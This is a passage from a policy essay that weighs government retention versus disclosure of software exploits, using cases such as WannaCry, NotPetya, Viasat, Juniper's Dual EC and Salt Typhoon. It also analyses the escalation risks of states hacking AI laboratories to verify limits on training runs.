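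These users apparently got the tool from a common source instead of developing it themselves. Each had changed the code that delivered it, and some did not fully understand what they had. The first group's version tried to attack phones with an exploit that did not match the phones' software. A comment in Russian in another version suggests that its users did not know whether one step was still necessary.

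Schneier (2026), in *DarkSword Malware*, calls the iPhone hacking tool "probably government designed". Google does not say so, and its evidence would also fit a commercial developer with several customers. DarkSword is therefore weak evidence about how well governments guard their exploits. It is better evidence of how quickly such a tool can spread, since Google saw at least three separate groups using it within about two months. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple finished fixing them in early 2026. Earlier disclosure by the developer would have protected people whose phones were fully up to date but still vulnerable.

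### Who is to blame when a patch already exists?

Two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the NSA's loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. The comparison is right that whoever keeps a dangerous thing has a duty to guard it. But the theft of an exploit is harder to notice than the theft of a missile, because copying an exploit leaves the original in place. A software maker can also release a patch that makes every copy of the exploit useless against the machines that install it.

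Smith had reasons to direct attention to the NSA. Microsoft had written the faulty code and released a free patch for Windows XP only after the attack. But he conceded that the company bore the "first responsibility" and acknowledged that many customers had left their computers unpatched for two months.

How much of the harm better patching could have prevented depends on when the fixes came out:

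| Attack | Fixes complete | Attack seen | Time to install them |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | March 2017 | May 2017 | 59 days |
| Coruna, Ukrainian websites | January 2024 | Summer 2025 | About a year and a half |
| Coruna, fake financial websites | January 2024 | End of 2025 | Nearly two years |
| DarkSword, Saudi Arabia | Early 2026 | November 2025 | None |

For Coruna, the dates refer to the browser flaws. In the first three attacks, people who had installed the available updates were safe, so defenders of retention are largely correct that unpatched systems caused much of the harm. But this defence is weaker than it seems, because an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw already knows that patching is slow. Before WannaCry, NHS inspectors had assessed the security of 88 trusts and failed every one. Two days into the emergency, only 44% of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary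 patches. A review board that assumes everyone will update within a week of a leak underestimates the harm the leak would do.

Slow patching also weakens the case for disclosure in one respect, because a patch endangers any machine that never receives it. The scanners running XP may have been endangered this way after 2014. Early disclosure therefore mainly benefits people who update late or replace their equipment every few years. For products as common as Windows and the iPhone, they probably far outnumber people who never do either.

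### Are the known leaks typical?

Supporters of retention can also object that these cases are a biased sample. The public hears about an exploit when thieves publish it or criminals use it, but not when an agency uses it quietly until a software change stops it from working. If the United States has kept hundreds of flaws secret over the years, the few that caused disasters are weak evidence about the average one.

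The objection is right that the known cases leave out exploits that never leaked, but they also leave out thefts that nobody noticed, which biases the record in the other direction. The CIA's reviewers wrote that if a hostile state had taken the Vault 7 data and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". A Chinese or Russian agency that stole an iPhone exploit would have good reason to keep the theft secret and use the exploit, perhaps against American AI laboratories.

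An average over single exploits is also misleading, because thieves take many at once. The Shadow Brokers offered dozens of NSA tools, and Jason Healey estimated that the NSA's whole stock of exploitable flaws was also in the dozens. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one tool may use several flaws or none, but they suggest that a single theft can compromise a large part of what an agency holds.

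Counting thefts may make more sense. There were three known American losses in the ten years from 2016 to 2025, or 0.3 a year. If losses happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in any three years is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.9</sup>, or 59%. But three events are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.9 a year, which puts the three-year chance between 17% and 93%. Starting the count in the year the leaks began makes the rate look higher, while undetected thefts make it look lower.

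The risk that an exploit will leak depends on how many organisations have it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten American agencies and contractors hold collections of exploits and are equally likely to lose them. An exploit that only one of them holds has a 9% chance of leaking within three years. If three hold it, the chance is 24%, which is higher than the 16% chance, based on RAND's yearly rate, that someone else will find the same flaw in that time. A review board that considers only whether someone else might find the flaw could overlook the larger risk.

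## Who else is harmed when a state operation spreads or disables shared systems?

A government can harm bystanders by using an exploit, even if no one ever steals or leaks it. The code may copy itself onto strangers' computers. The operation may shut down a service that the target shares with other people, or another intruder may later take over the entry point that the operation relies on.

### NotPetya and the $10 billion estimate

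In June 2017, Russian operatives used a Ukrainian accounting program, M.E.Doc, to distribute a destructive program called NotPetya. They broke into M.E.Doc's servers and sent NotPetya to its users as an update, according to the trade blog Smarter MSP. NotPetya then spread using EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit, and passwords it found in the memory of infected computers. Microsoft's patch blocked EternalBlue, so installing it would have protected the hospitals that WannaCry hit. It was not enough against NotPetya, which could still spread using the stolen passwords.

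NotPetya soon reached companies with no part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that ports closed around the world and that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. A WIRED list on the magazine site Zinio puts the drug maker Merck's loss at $870 million and also includes FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Mondelēz and Reckitt Benckiser. Together, the six companies lost about $2.3 billion.

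The usual figure for the total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, then President Trump's senior cybersecurity official, confirmed to WIRED, as quoted by the blogger Xanni (2018). The White House does not appear to have published its method, so outsiders can't tell how it counted lost sales or the losses of small firms. The named companies account for less than a quarter of the total.

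The estimate is also a poor measure of harm to bystanders, because it includes the Ukrainian victims the attackers meant to hit. Axios cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but ESET was probably describing where the infected computers were. If the figure referred to money, the six foreign companies' $2.3 billion in losses would have to fit within the other 20%, and the total would be at least $11.4 billion even if nobody else abroad had lost anything. The $2.3 billion is a safer minimum for the harm outside Ukraine.

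### Viasat and the wind turbines

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to the internet through the KA-SAT satellite. American and European officials blamed Russia, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian cyberattack takes down satellite communications in Ukraine*.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the satellite company's own account, reports that the attackers got into the network's management system through a misconfigured remote-access device, then sent the modems legitimate commands that overwrote part of their memory. The attack did not depend on a secret software flaw, so a government that disclosed every zero-day could still do the same kind of damage.

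The KA-SAT attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Viasat says government users it managed directly were unaffected, while CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists Ukrainian military and government agencies among the victims. Both may be right, since an agency could have bought the consumer service through a distributor.

Enercon, a German maker of wind turbines, was also a victim. It lost its remote link to 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a total capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Enercon said in a statement, published as EVWind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, that the turbines were never in danger and that grid operators could still limit their output. But the company could not monitor the turbines for faults, so owners had to report problems themselves. Some reports describe the outage more seriously,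 as a loss of remote control.

Viasat largely stabilised its network within hours. But Enercon's technicians had to visit wind farms to replace modems, and many of the farms had no backup connection. By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, over 95% of the affected turbines were back online.

### How many people depend on one cloud operator?

Large data centres have many more users than KA-SAT did. An accidental outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, gives some idea of how many people an attack on a large data centre could affect. The outage began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*.

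The outage started when two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Other Amazon services could no longer find the database, and customers could no longer start new servers. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but a backlog of failed requests kept other services from recovering for almost twelve more hours. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre system heard busy tones or silence.

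*AWS Disruption Exposes Fragility in Critical Cloud Infrastructure*, from the digest Briefly, gives a rough count of thousands of affected companies in more than 60 countries. Amazon confirms that the trouble spread beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers worldwide could not use Redshift, a data analysis service, because a defect made it rely on a system in Virginia.

Servers already running when the outage began stayed healthy, so a training run on them could probably have continued while the operator's other customers waited. An attacker who disabled the same management software might therefore harm thousands of bystanders without stopping the target.

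Iran's drone strikes of March 2026 are the closest known case of a state deliberately disabling shared data centres. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud customers often protect themselves by keeping copies in separate buildings in the same region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that this protection failed in the UAE because the strikes disabled two of the three groups of buildings there at once.

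IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that UAE residents could not pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances after the strikes. Six months later, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones (notice quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A cyberattack that left the machines intact would probably cause less permanent loss, but it could cut off just as many people on the first day.

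It is less clear whether the strikes hurt the American war effort. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but that the military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

### Juniper's changed lock

Juniper Networks sold devices that encrypt traffic between an organisation's offices. In 2008 it began generating the secret keys with Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA designed. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened next from dozens of versions of the software.

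Dual EC uses two public points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, related by a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. The generator multiplies *Q* by a secret number *s* and releases most of the result. Someone who knows *d* can recover the point *sQ* from this output and multiply it by *d*. That gives *sP*, from which the generator derives its next secret number, so they can predict its later output, including encryption keys. There is no publicly known way to do this without *d*.

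In 2012, an intruder replaced the *Q* in Juniper's code with a different one. The output looked as random as before, but the intruder presumably knew the new *d* and could decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper unknowingly distributed the altered software until December 2015. Bloomberg later reported that the Defense Department, a major customer, had insisted on Dual EC, and that hackers linked to the Chinese government made the change. Its report, carried on the BreachExchange mailing list, cites people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document.

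Juniper chose its own *Q* instead of the standard one and never explained how, so nobody outside the company knows whether anyone held the original key. The case therefore doesn't prove, as people often claim, that a government's back door will end up serving its enemies. But if a government did hold the key, the intruder needed to change only a few numbers to take over its access. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding such access to a program built without it usually takes much larger changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice.

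### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

American law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police and intelligence agencies can intercept calls with a court order. In 2024, investigators found that a Chinese state-backed group, Salt Typhoon, had gained access to some of these systems. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers stole customers' call records and some private communications. The hackers also copied information subject to court-ordered requests.

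The hackers did not necessarily get in through the wiretap systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes an FBI official who said that at two of the companies, the hackers explored other parts of the network first. The case is therefore weak evidence that lawful access helps intruders get in, but better evidence that once inside, one government's hackers will take an interest in a system built for another's spying. The group also did not rely on secret flaws, according to an FBI official quoted by CyberScoop, who said that zero-days were "not what we saw in Salt Typhoon".

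A report for CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecoms networks, but the agency kept it from the public for four years, according to Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the breaches. That is hard to establish. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through the old signalling protocol, one of the weaknesses in the report, though one official said they used it for early reconnaissance.

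### What would this mean for watching AI laboratories?

The harm to others depends mostly on where an agency breaks in and what it does there:

| Operation against an AI developer | Closest case | Who else could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading chosen phones and accounts | None of the destructive cases | People who write to the staff |
| Breaking into a phone or chat company | Salt Typhoon | Its other customers, who lose privacy |
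| Weakening a product that the developer uses | Juniper | Everyone who relies on the product |
| Disabling a shared data centre or power supply | Viasat | Other users, who lose the service |
| Releasing code that spreads by itself | NotPetya | Anyone whose computers it can reach |

An agency can read a dozen engineers' phones without using code that copies itself or disables anything, so NotPetya and Viasat are bad arguments against this kind of spying. If the agency uses an undisclosed iPhone flaw, the decision to keep the flaw secret has already exposed other iPhone owners, and the operation adds little to that harm unless the target captures the exploit.

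Quiet collection can still hurt outsiders if someone steals the data. In February 2026, the FBI found an intrusion into a system that stored surveillance data. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) reports that the breach could help a foreign government work out whom the FBI was watching, though the link to China was unconfirmed. An agency that monitored AI developers would hold a similar list of targets, and perhaps copies of their research notes, so one breach could expose secrets from many laboratories.

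An agency may be tempted to take greater risks to reach a well-protected target. Stuxnet's makers used self-spreading code to reach an isolated plant, and a secret AI project on an isolated network presents the same problem. An agency that can't choose a particular machine to break into might infect many and hope that one of them leads inside.

### When the forbidden run shares a building

Disrupting a data centre is most likely to harm bystanders when the forbidden run is only part of its work. Suppose a 200 MW run is hidden in a declared 1,000 MW site that also serves ordinary customers. A complete loss of cooling would stop the run and the other four-fifths of the site's work. A partial failure might be worse for the customers. If the attack halved the power, the remaining 500 MW would still power the run, and a government determined to finish it could cut off everyone else.

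If a state attacked the public electricity supply, nearby homes and shops might lose power before the training stopped, because many data centres have backup generators and most of their neighbours do not. A power plant that supplies only the data centre would be a more selective target.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to keep cities out of the crossfire. Distance helps less against cyberattacks than against missiles, because a hospital can depend on a data centre a thousand kilometres away. They also suggest that coordination between states could reduce the risk of disabling sites that only run consumer services. That would help protect purely civilian sites, but not the customers of a site that also hosts a targeted AI project.

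If a developer rents chips abroad, the data centre may belong to a company in a neutral country whose other customers have nothing to do with the dispute. An operation against a government's training run in a purpose-built data centre with its own power plant would put few bystanders at risk. Such sites are also the easiest for satellites to find.

### Can careful aim protect bystanders?

A careful agency might do less damage to bystanders than most past destructive attacks have done. Russia was behind NotPetya and, according to Western officials, the Viasat attack, and it may not have cared much about damage outside Ukraine. Stuxnet's makers, however, evidently took care to spare other people's machinery.

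Even the Viasat attack caused failures in only one consumer section of the KA-SAT network and left the satellite unharmed. A factory reset could restore the modems. The attackers sent commands to chosen devices instead of releasing a self-spreading program, so the damage could not keep growing as NotPetya's did.

But careful attackers also need to know who depends on the system they plan to disable, and even its operator may not know. Viasat sold its service wholesale, so its distributors dealt with the people who used the modems. Amazon had designed its services to keep failures within one region, yet the Redshift defect affected customers in every region. A foreign agency would have to trace these dependencies from outside. It could limit the damage more reliably by interfering with a single job on chosen servers than by attacking the cooling, but it would need much deeper access.

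The known cases are also a biased sample, as with leaked exploits, because successful quiet operations rarely become public. The Dutch surveillance of Cozy Bear became public only because officials talked to reporters. Some harm also stays hidden because people may never learn that an intruder has read their secrets. According to The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021), the altered Juniper software potentially exposed telecommunications companies and US military agencies to years of spying, with no outage to alert them.

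## Would the target see spying or preparation for attack?

A government that finds a foreign intruder in one of its AI laboratories has to guess what the intruder wanted. States have long faced a similar problem with armies. When a state strengthens its forces because it feels unsafe, its neighbours can't be sure that the new forces are only for defence, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

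*The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan's short statement of the argument in his 2017 book, argues that hacking makes the problem worse. A state that wants the option of damaging a rival's network has to break in long beforehand to study the target and tailor its code, though it may never intend to use the option. States also break into foreign networks purely to defend their own, by finding out what the other side's hackers are planning. A target that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether it is there for one of these reasons or is starting an attack. The target has reason to fear an attack, since the hackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intruder has.

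An extract from the book describes a defensive intrusion. The NSA code-named a group of Chinese hackers BYZANTINE CANDOR, then hacked into five of the computers the group worked from. Using documents that Edward Snowden leaked, Buchanan reports that the Americans learned whom the group planned to target next, including White House officials, and obtained its new tools. This helped the NSA protect American networks. If the Chinese had found the Americans on those five machines, they could not have confirmed that the purpose was defensive.

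Satellite surveillance is less likely to be mistaken for preparation for attack, because a satellite can't switch off the data centre it photographs. According to a Lawfare review of the book, states in other kinds of conflict can gather defensive intelligence largely from a distance.

Buchanan expects leaders to judge an intrusion by how much they trust the intruder's government, how important the network is, and how threatening they find hacking in general. By those standards, China would probably see an American intrusion into one of its leading AI laboratories as threatening, and the United States would probably see a Chinese intrusion the same way.

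### An intruder in the scheduling software

Suppose an American agency has broken into a Chinese laboratory's scheduling software to find out whether the laboratory has begun a forbidden training run. On day 70 of a 100-day run, the laboratory's security staff notice that a stranger is using an administrator's account. They can work out roughly when the intruder arrived and which records were copied. But an account that can list every job can often cancel jobs too, and the logs don't show whether the intruder meant to cancel any.

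The staff can get some clues from what the intruder did. An intruder who only copied job records looks like a spy, although a saboteur would start by copying the same records to learn which chips the run was using. An intruder in the cooling system's controls looks worse, because those controls reveal little about what a model is for. An agency that only wants to watch can therefore seem less threatening by staying out of such systems, but only if the target believes it has found the whole intrusion.

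Chinese leaders can easily decide to close the account, but it is harder to decide whether to strike at American AI projects before the Americans try again. If striking would do China harm *C*, and suffering sabotage without having struck would do it harm *L*, a strike looks worthwhile when the leaders think the probability of sabotage is greater than *C*/*L*. In an ordinary year, *C* might be half of *L*, so they would hold back unless they thought sabotage more likely than not. If they believe that whoever loses the next few months will be permanently at the winner's mercy, *L* might be twenty times *C*, and the same evidence in the logs could lead them to strike, because a probability of just over 5% would be enough.

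The formula assumes that striking first would prevent the entire loss. A cyberattack that delays the Americans by two months would prevent only part of it, so the leaders would need to be more suspicious than the formula implies before they struck.

In Washington, the agency has lost its view of the run thirty days before the end. Officials don't know whether the Chinese caught the intruder or just replaced a server. If the agency still has a second way in, they have to decide whether to keep watching or to use it for sabotage while they can. Buchanan's book suggests that an intruder can wait indefinitely before doing damage, which would reduce the pressure to act soon. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), Rebecca Slayton disagrees, because access to isolated systems is hard to keep, the risk of discovery grows with time, and the target may change its computers at any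 time.

Chinese leaders can follow the same reasoning. Even if they accept that the Americans broke in only to watch, they may expect the Americans to decide on sabotage in the last month. The Americans could explain that they were only monitoring, but this would confirm the break-in, and a saboteur would give the same explanation.

### Have discovered intrusions led to escalation?

The record is more reassuring than this example. In the roundtable, Jon Lindsay, the political scientist who doubted that Stuxnet achieved much, accepts that hacking could cause accidental escalation but notes that "so far" it has not. States that have suffered damaging attacks or large spying campaigns have done nothing, imposed sanctions, or responded secretly and with restraint. Buchanan recalls that an American spy plane flew over Soviet territory by mistake during the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Lindsay replies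 that this did not start a war.

Lindsay also cites war games that Jacquelyn Schneider ran with American officials and military personnel. The players avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative. Later they preferred conventional weapons, which seemed more effective. He adds that discovering an intrusion can make a state back down, if it learns from the intrusion that it would lose a war. And an agency with good access has a reason not to sabotage the target's systems, because a failed attempt would reveal its tools and end the spying.

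These are good reasons to expect restraint in ordinary times. But in most of the cases behind them, the target risked losing secrets, money or some equipment, and its leaders did not think its survival was at stake. Lindsay himself notes that Buchanan expects the worst dynamics only when vital systems are involved and a crisis is already unstable. A training run that both governments think will settle the balance of power would meet both conditions. The spying state also has less reason to preserve its access near the end of such a run, because a source that could report for another five years is worth much less if the rival's model will be ready next week.

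Uncertainty about who the intruder is can make retaliation either less or more likely. Nina Kollars, another of the reviewers, suggests that a government may hold back because it can't be sure that another state was responsible. An intruder at an AI laboratory could be working for a competitor or a criminal gang. Joseph Nye notes in the introduction that some Chinese hackers worked for the army from nine to five and for themselves in the evening. When tensions are high, however, leaders may blame the state they fear most.

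### When the monitor is also a competitor

An agency that can read a laboratory's files can usually copy them, so a programme that began as monitoring can speed up the AI race it was meant to slow.

Stealing the model itself at least involves copying far more data than monitoring does. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a laboratory that keeps good records of its network traffic may notice that much data leaving. But the description of a better training method can fit on a few pages. The agency may need those pages to judge how capable the resulting model will be, and in that case monitoring the run and stealing the method are the same act. The agency could withhold the method from its own country's developers, but the rival could not check whether it had.

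If the leading laboratory concludes that its methods have leaked, it will assume its lead is smaller than it had thought. It may then cut safety tests to go faster, or move the project somewhere better hidden. Either response would alarm the government trying to monitor it.

An agreement would not remove the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists leaks of sensitive information among the risks of its verification system. The draft agreement would cap training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would leave better methods as one of the main ways to build a more capable model. The draft would therefore restrict research into those methods too, so agencies checking for violations would be looking for the documents that a cheat would most want.

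Theft might also calm some governments. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A country that can copy the leader's model has less reason to fear being left powerless. But theft makes things worse for a government that mainly fears losing control of AI, because a second state then has the same dangerous model and probably understands it less well.

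American reactions to the copying of AI models give some idea of how governments respond. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* explains that he was describing distillation, in which the groups sent the models large numbers of questions through proxy accounts without breaking into the companies' systems. Kratsios said the administration would share intelligence about these campaigns with AI companies and help them develop defences. Axios noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's visit to Beijing, planned for the following month.

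A public accusation and better defences fit Lindsay's view that governments usually hold back, but the harm in this case was limited. Kratsios himself argued that models built by distillation might be unreliable, whereas a stolen copy of the original weights would be as reliable as the original. After accusing China of copying on this scale, American officials would also find it hard to believe that a Chinese intruder inside the same companies was only checking their compliance with an agreement.

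### Would a treaty protect the spy?

The members of an AI agreement could try to make monitoring less provocative by declaring it legitimate. Arms control treaties did this for satellites. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded them. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, contained similar promises. A state that blinded a satellite, or covered a missile silo to hide it from one, would have violated these treaties.

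This protection probably does not extend to hacking. The treaties did not define national technical means, but they protected only those that a state used in line with generally recognised principles of international law. States disagree on whether breaking into computers meets that test. Applying the duty not to interfere to hacking would also have absurd results. A laboratory that installed a security update on its employees' phones might be interfering with a protected form of verification, and one that encrypted its messages might be guilty of concealment.

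The nearest precedent is SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force. It barred each side from encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests when this would impede verification. But the other side could listen to those signals from outside, without breaking into anything.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would support independent efforts by the United States and China to verify compliance, and it gives their intelligence agencies part of the work of finding AI chips. Its enforcement measures also include disrupting the development of superintelligence "if needed". A target that found an intruder would have to guess whether the intruder was gathering information, which the agreement encourages, or preparing to enforce it. The members could list the systems that foreign agencies may read, but a government willing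 to accept that would probably prefer to give inspectors authorized access.

### When does hacking break international law?

No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage, though states punish spies under their own laws. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the best-known study of how international law applies to hacking, is a non-binding work that legal experts wrote at the invitation of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre. It concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, but that the method may be. Most of the experts thought that copying data remotely broke no rule, and most thought that sending an agent into another country to plug in a device violated that country's sovereignty. On that view, the law is stricter about spying on isolated networks, where a covert AI project is most likely to be.

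Governments disagree more widely than the experts. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no specific rule of sovereignty for hacking beyond the existing ban on intervening in another state's affairs. France said in 2019 that a state can violate French sovereignty by penetrating French computer systems. The African Union's 2024 common position treats any unauthorised access by one state to computer infrastructure in another as unlawful, and China's official statements strongly emphasise sovereignty in cyberspace. A British official may therefore sincerely regard reading a laboratory's files as lawful, while the country that owns the laboratory regards it as a violation.

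The limits on destructive operations are clearer. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force, and lawyers commonly count a cyberattack as force if its scale and effects resemble those of an attack with conventional weapons. The first *Tallinn Manual*, from 2013, describes Stuxnet as a use of force but records disagreement among its experts over whether it was an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to defend itself by force.

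The law is less settled for sabotage that breaks no machines. Tallinn Manual 2.0 reports that its experts could not agree on whether a state violates sovereignty by altering or deleting data without causing physical damage or loss of function. Secretly spoiling a training run, the first kind of sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder, is close to this disputed area.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue more broadly that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. The argument has moral force if the danger is as great as they think, but it is legally weak. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers would include an imminent one, but a state that trains a model has not yet attacked anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave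 escalation, but expect norms to change.

A treaty that forbids a training run would give states a better legal basis for sabotaging it. When one state breaks its obligations to another, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be illegal and are meant to make the first state comply. Interrupting the forbidden run might qualify. Without such a treaty, the saboteur would find it much harder to point to a breach.

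### American cyber policy in 2026

Recent American policy gives a target more reason to suspect an attack. In March, the White House (2026) released a national cyber strategy that calls for using American capabilities in "both offensive and defensive missions". The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that the strategy suggests a more aggressive posture, although each of its six main themes mirrors earlier policy. The report's summary of the strategy describes AI as a technology to promote and to use in defending networks, and does not mention foreign training runs as a target.

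One of the expert reactions in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* identifies an ambiguity in the strategy. Its language about shaping adversaries' behaviour implies that they can avoid American attacks by acting differently, but much of the rest is about detecting and defeating them. The difference matters to a laboratory that finds an American intruder, because holding back from a dangerous project reduces its risk of attack only under the first policy.

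On 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets government agencies hire private firms to hack criminal groups abroad. Aaron Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, write that the memorandum raises new questions for participating firms. According to SC Media's *Trump allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against criminals* (2026), the work includes surveillance and disrupting or destroying systems. The programme covers only criminal groups, excludes those directly linked to foreign governments, and prohibits operations that would count as armed attacks, so it gives no authority to hack an ordinary AI developer.

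Even so, the memorandum acknowledges that surveillance missions may also disrupt systems, which is close to Buchanan's point. The programme will put more American hackers into foreign networks, and someone who finds one may not know which rules that hacker is following.

The Defense Department has been moving in the same direction. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that officials had previewed a plan emphasising offensive operations and AI.

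American experts are equally suspicious of Chinese hackers. Ferren, Segal and Doshi write in *The Cyber Gap* that China has built a hacking apparatus to gain leverage in peacetime and "wreak havoc during conflict". Officials who share that view would probably treat a Chinese intruder in an AI data centre as a saboteur until they had evidence otherwise.

### Does the danger come from the race or the watching?

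*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published in March 2025, criticised MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats its main objections. There is no obvious moment to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

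Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state may as well defy it, because obeying means giving up its AI programme, while defying it means losing the programme only if the sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can still be useful if it is tied to the riskiest methods, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI, because a determined rival might then choose a safer route. This is possible, but only if the rival believes that outsiders can tell which method it is using.

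They mainly answer, as they did to Arnold, that the danger comes from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that intelligence agencies don't need much excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, and neither do cyber commands to prepare attacks on its data centres.

The reply is right about the motive, since without a race few leaders would care what a laboratory's scheduling software contained. But it does not show that monitoring is harmless. The Chinese leaders in the example were already worried on day 69, and on day 70 they found an American intruder in their computers and had to decide how to respond. The remark about cyber commands also weakens the case for monitoring by hacking, because a target that believes it will assume that every intruder is preparing an attack.

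Mazarr's alternative has a similar difficulty. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress, which would make an intruder less frightening if the target trusted the promise. But he also wants the greatest possible knowledge of AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and it is hard to see how an agency would get that without hacking. He wants AI infrastructure to be able to survive an attack, partly by being hidden and dispersed, and from outside those precautions would look a lot like a covert training programme.

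The emphasis on survival is still useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. In the earlier formula, resilience reduces *L*, the loss from sabotage. If it cut *L* from twenty times *C* to four times, the leaders would hold back until their suspicion passed 25% instead of 5%.

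The danger of a discovered intrusion also depends on how suddenly a decisive lead could appear. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AI reaches human level or from the competitive race itself. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single month would be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research could produce a large lead within months or years.

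Mazarr concedes that leaders will act on what they believe, even if they are wrong. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not yet expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If Chinese leaders come to expect one, they will have much more reason to treat an American spy as a saboteur.

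## Which policies lie between keeping every exploit and disclosing every one?

A government that worries about leaks and about alarming its rivals can still hack AI developers with a small stockpile of exploits, or with none. It can also ask for access. It gives something up under each policy, and if it hacks, how much it loses depends mostly on how well the target maintains its software.

### Disclosing every flaw

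Under full disclosure, an agency immediately tells the product's maker about every flaw it finds. The agency loses its best way into up-to-date phones and chat services, and allies who share flaws in confidence would probably stop doing so. It can still use stolen passwords, badly configured equipment and flaws that the target has not patched, which have been enough for some very large operations. The Viasat attackers got in through a misconfigured device, and Salt Typhoon apparently used no zero-days.

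Disclosing a flaw protects the public only if someone fixes it. In the abstract that Schneier reproduces, Melissa Hathaway argues that disclosure must become a coordinated international effort and calls for sustained investment in automated repair. Maintainers already have a backlog, and a government that disclosed all its exploits would add to it. But if the NSA holds dozens of flaws, as Healey estimated, they would add very little to Anthropic's 26,153 findings.

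### Keeping fewer flaws, or keeping them for less time

A less drastic rule would let the agency keep only flaws specific to the target, such as a bug in a laboratory's own scheduling program, because these flaws endanger almost nobody else. The agency could not keep flaws in phones and chat services, so it would need a stolen password or an informant to reach the scheduling program.

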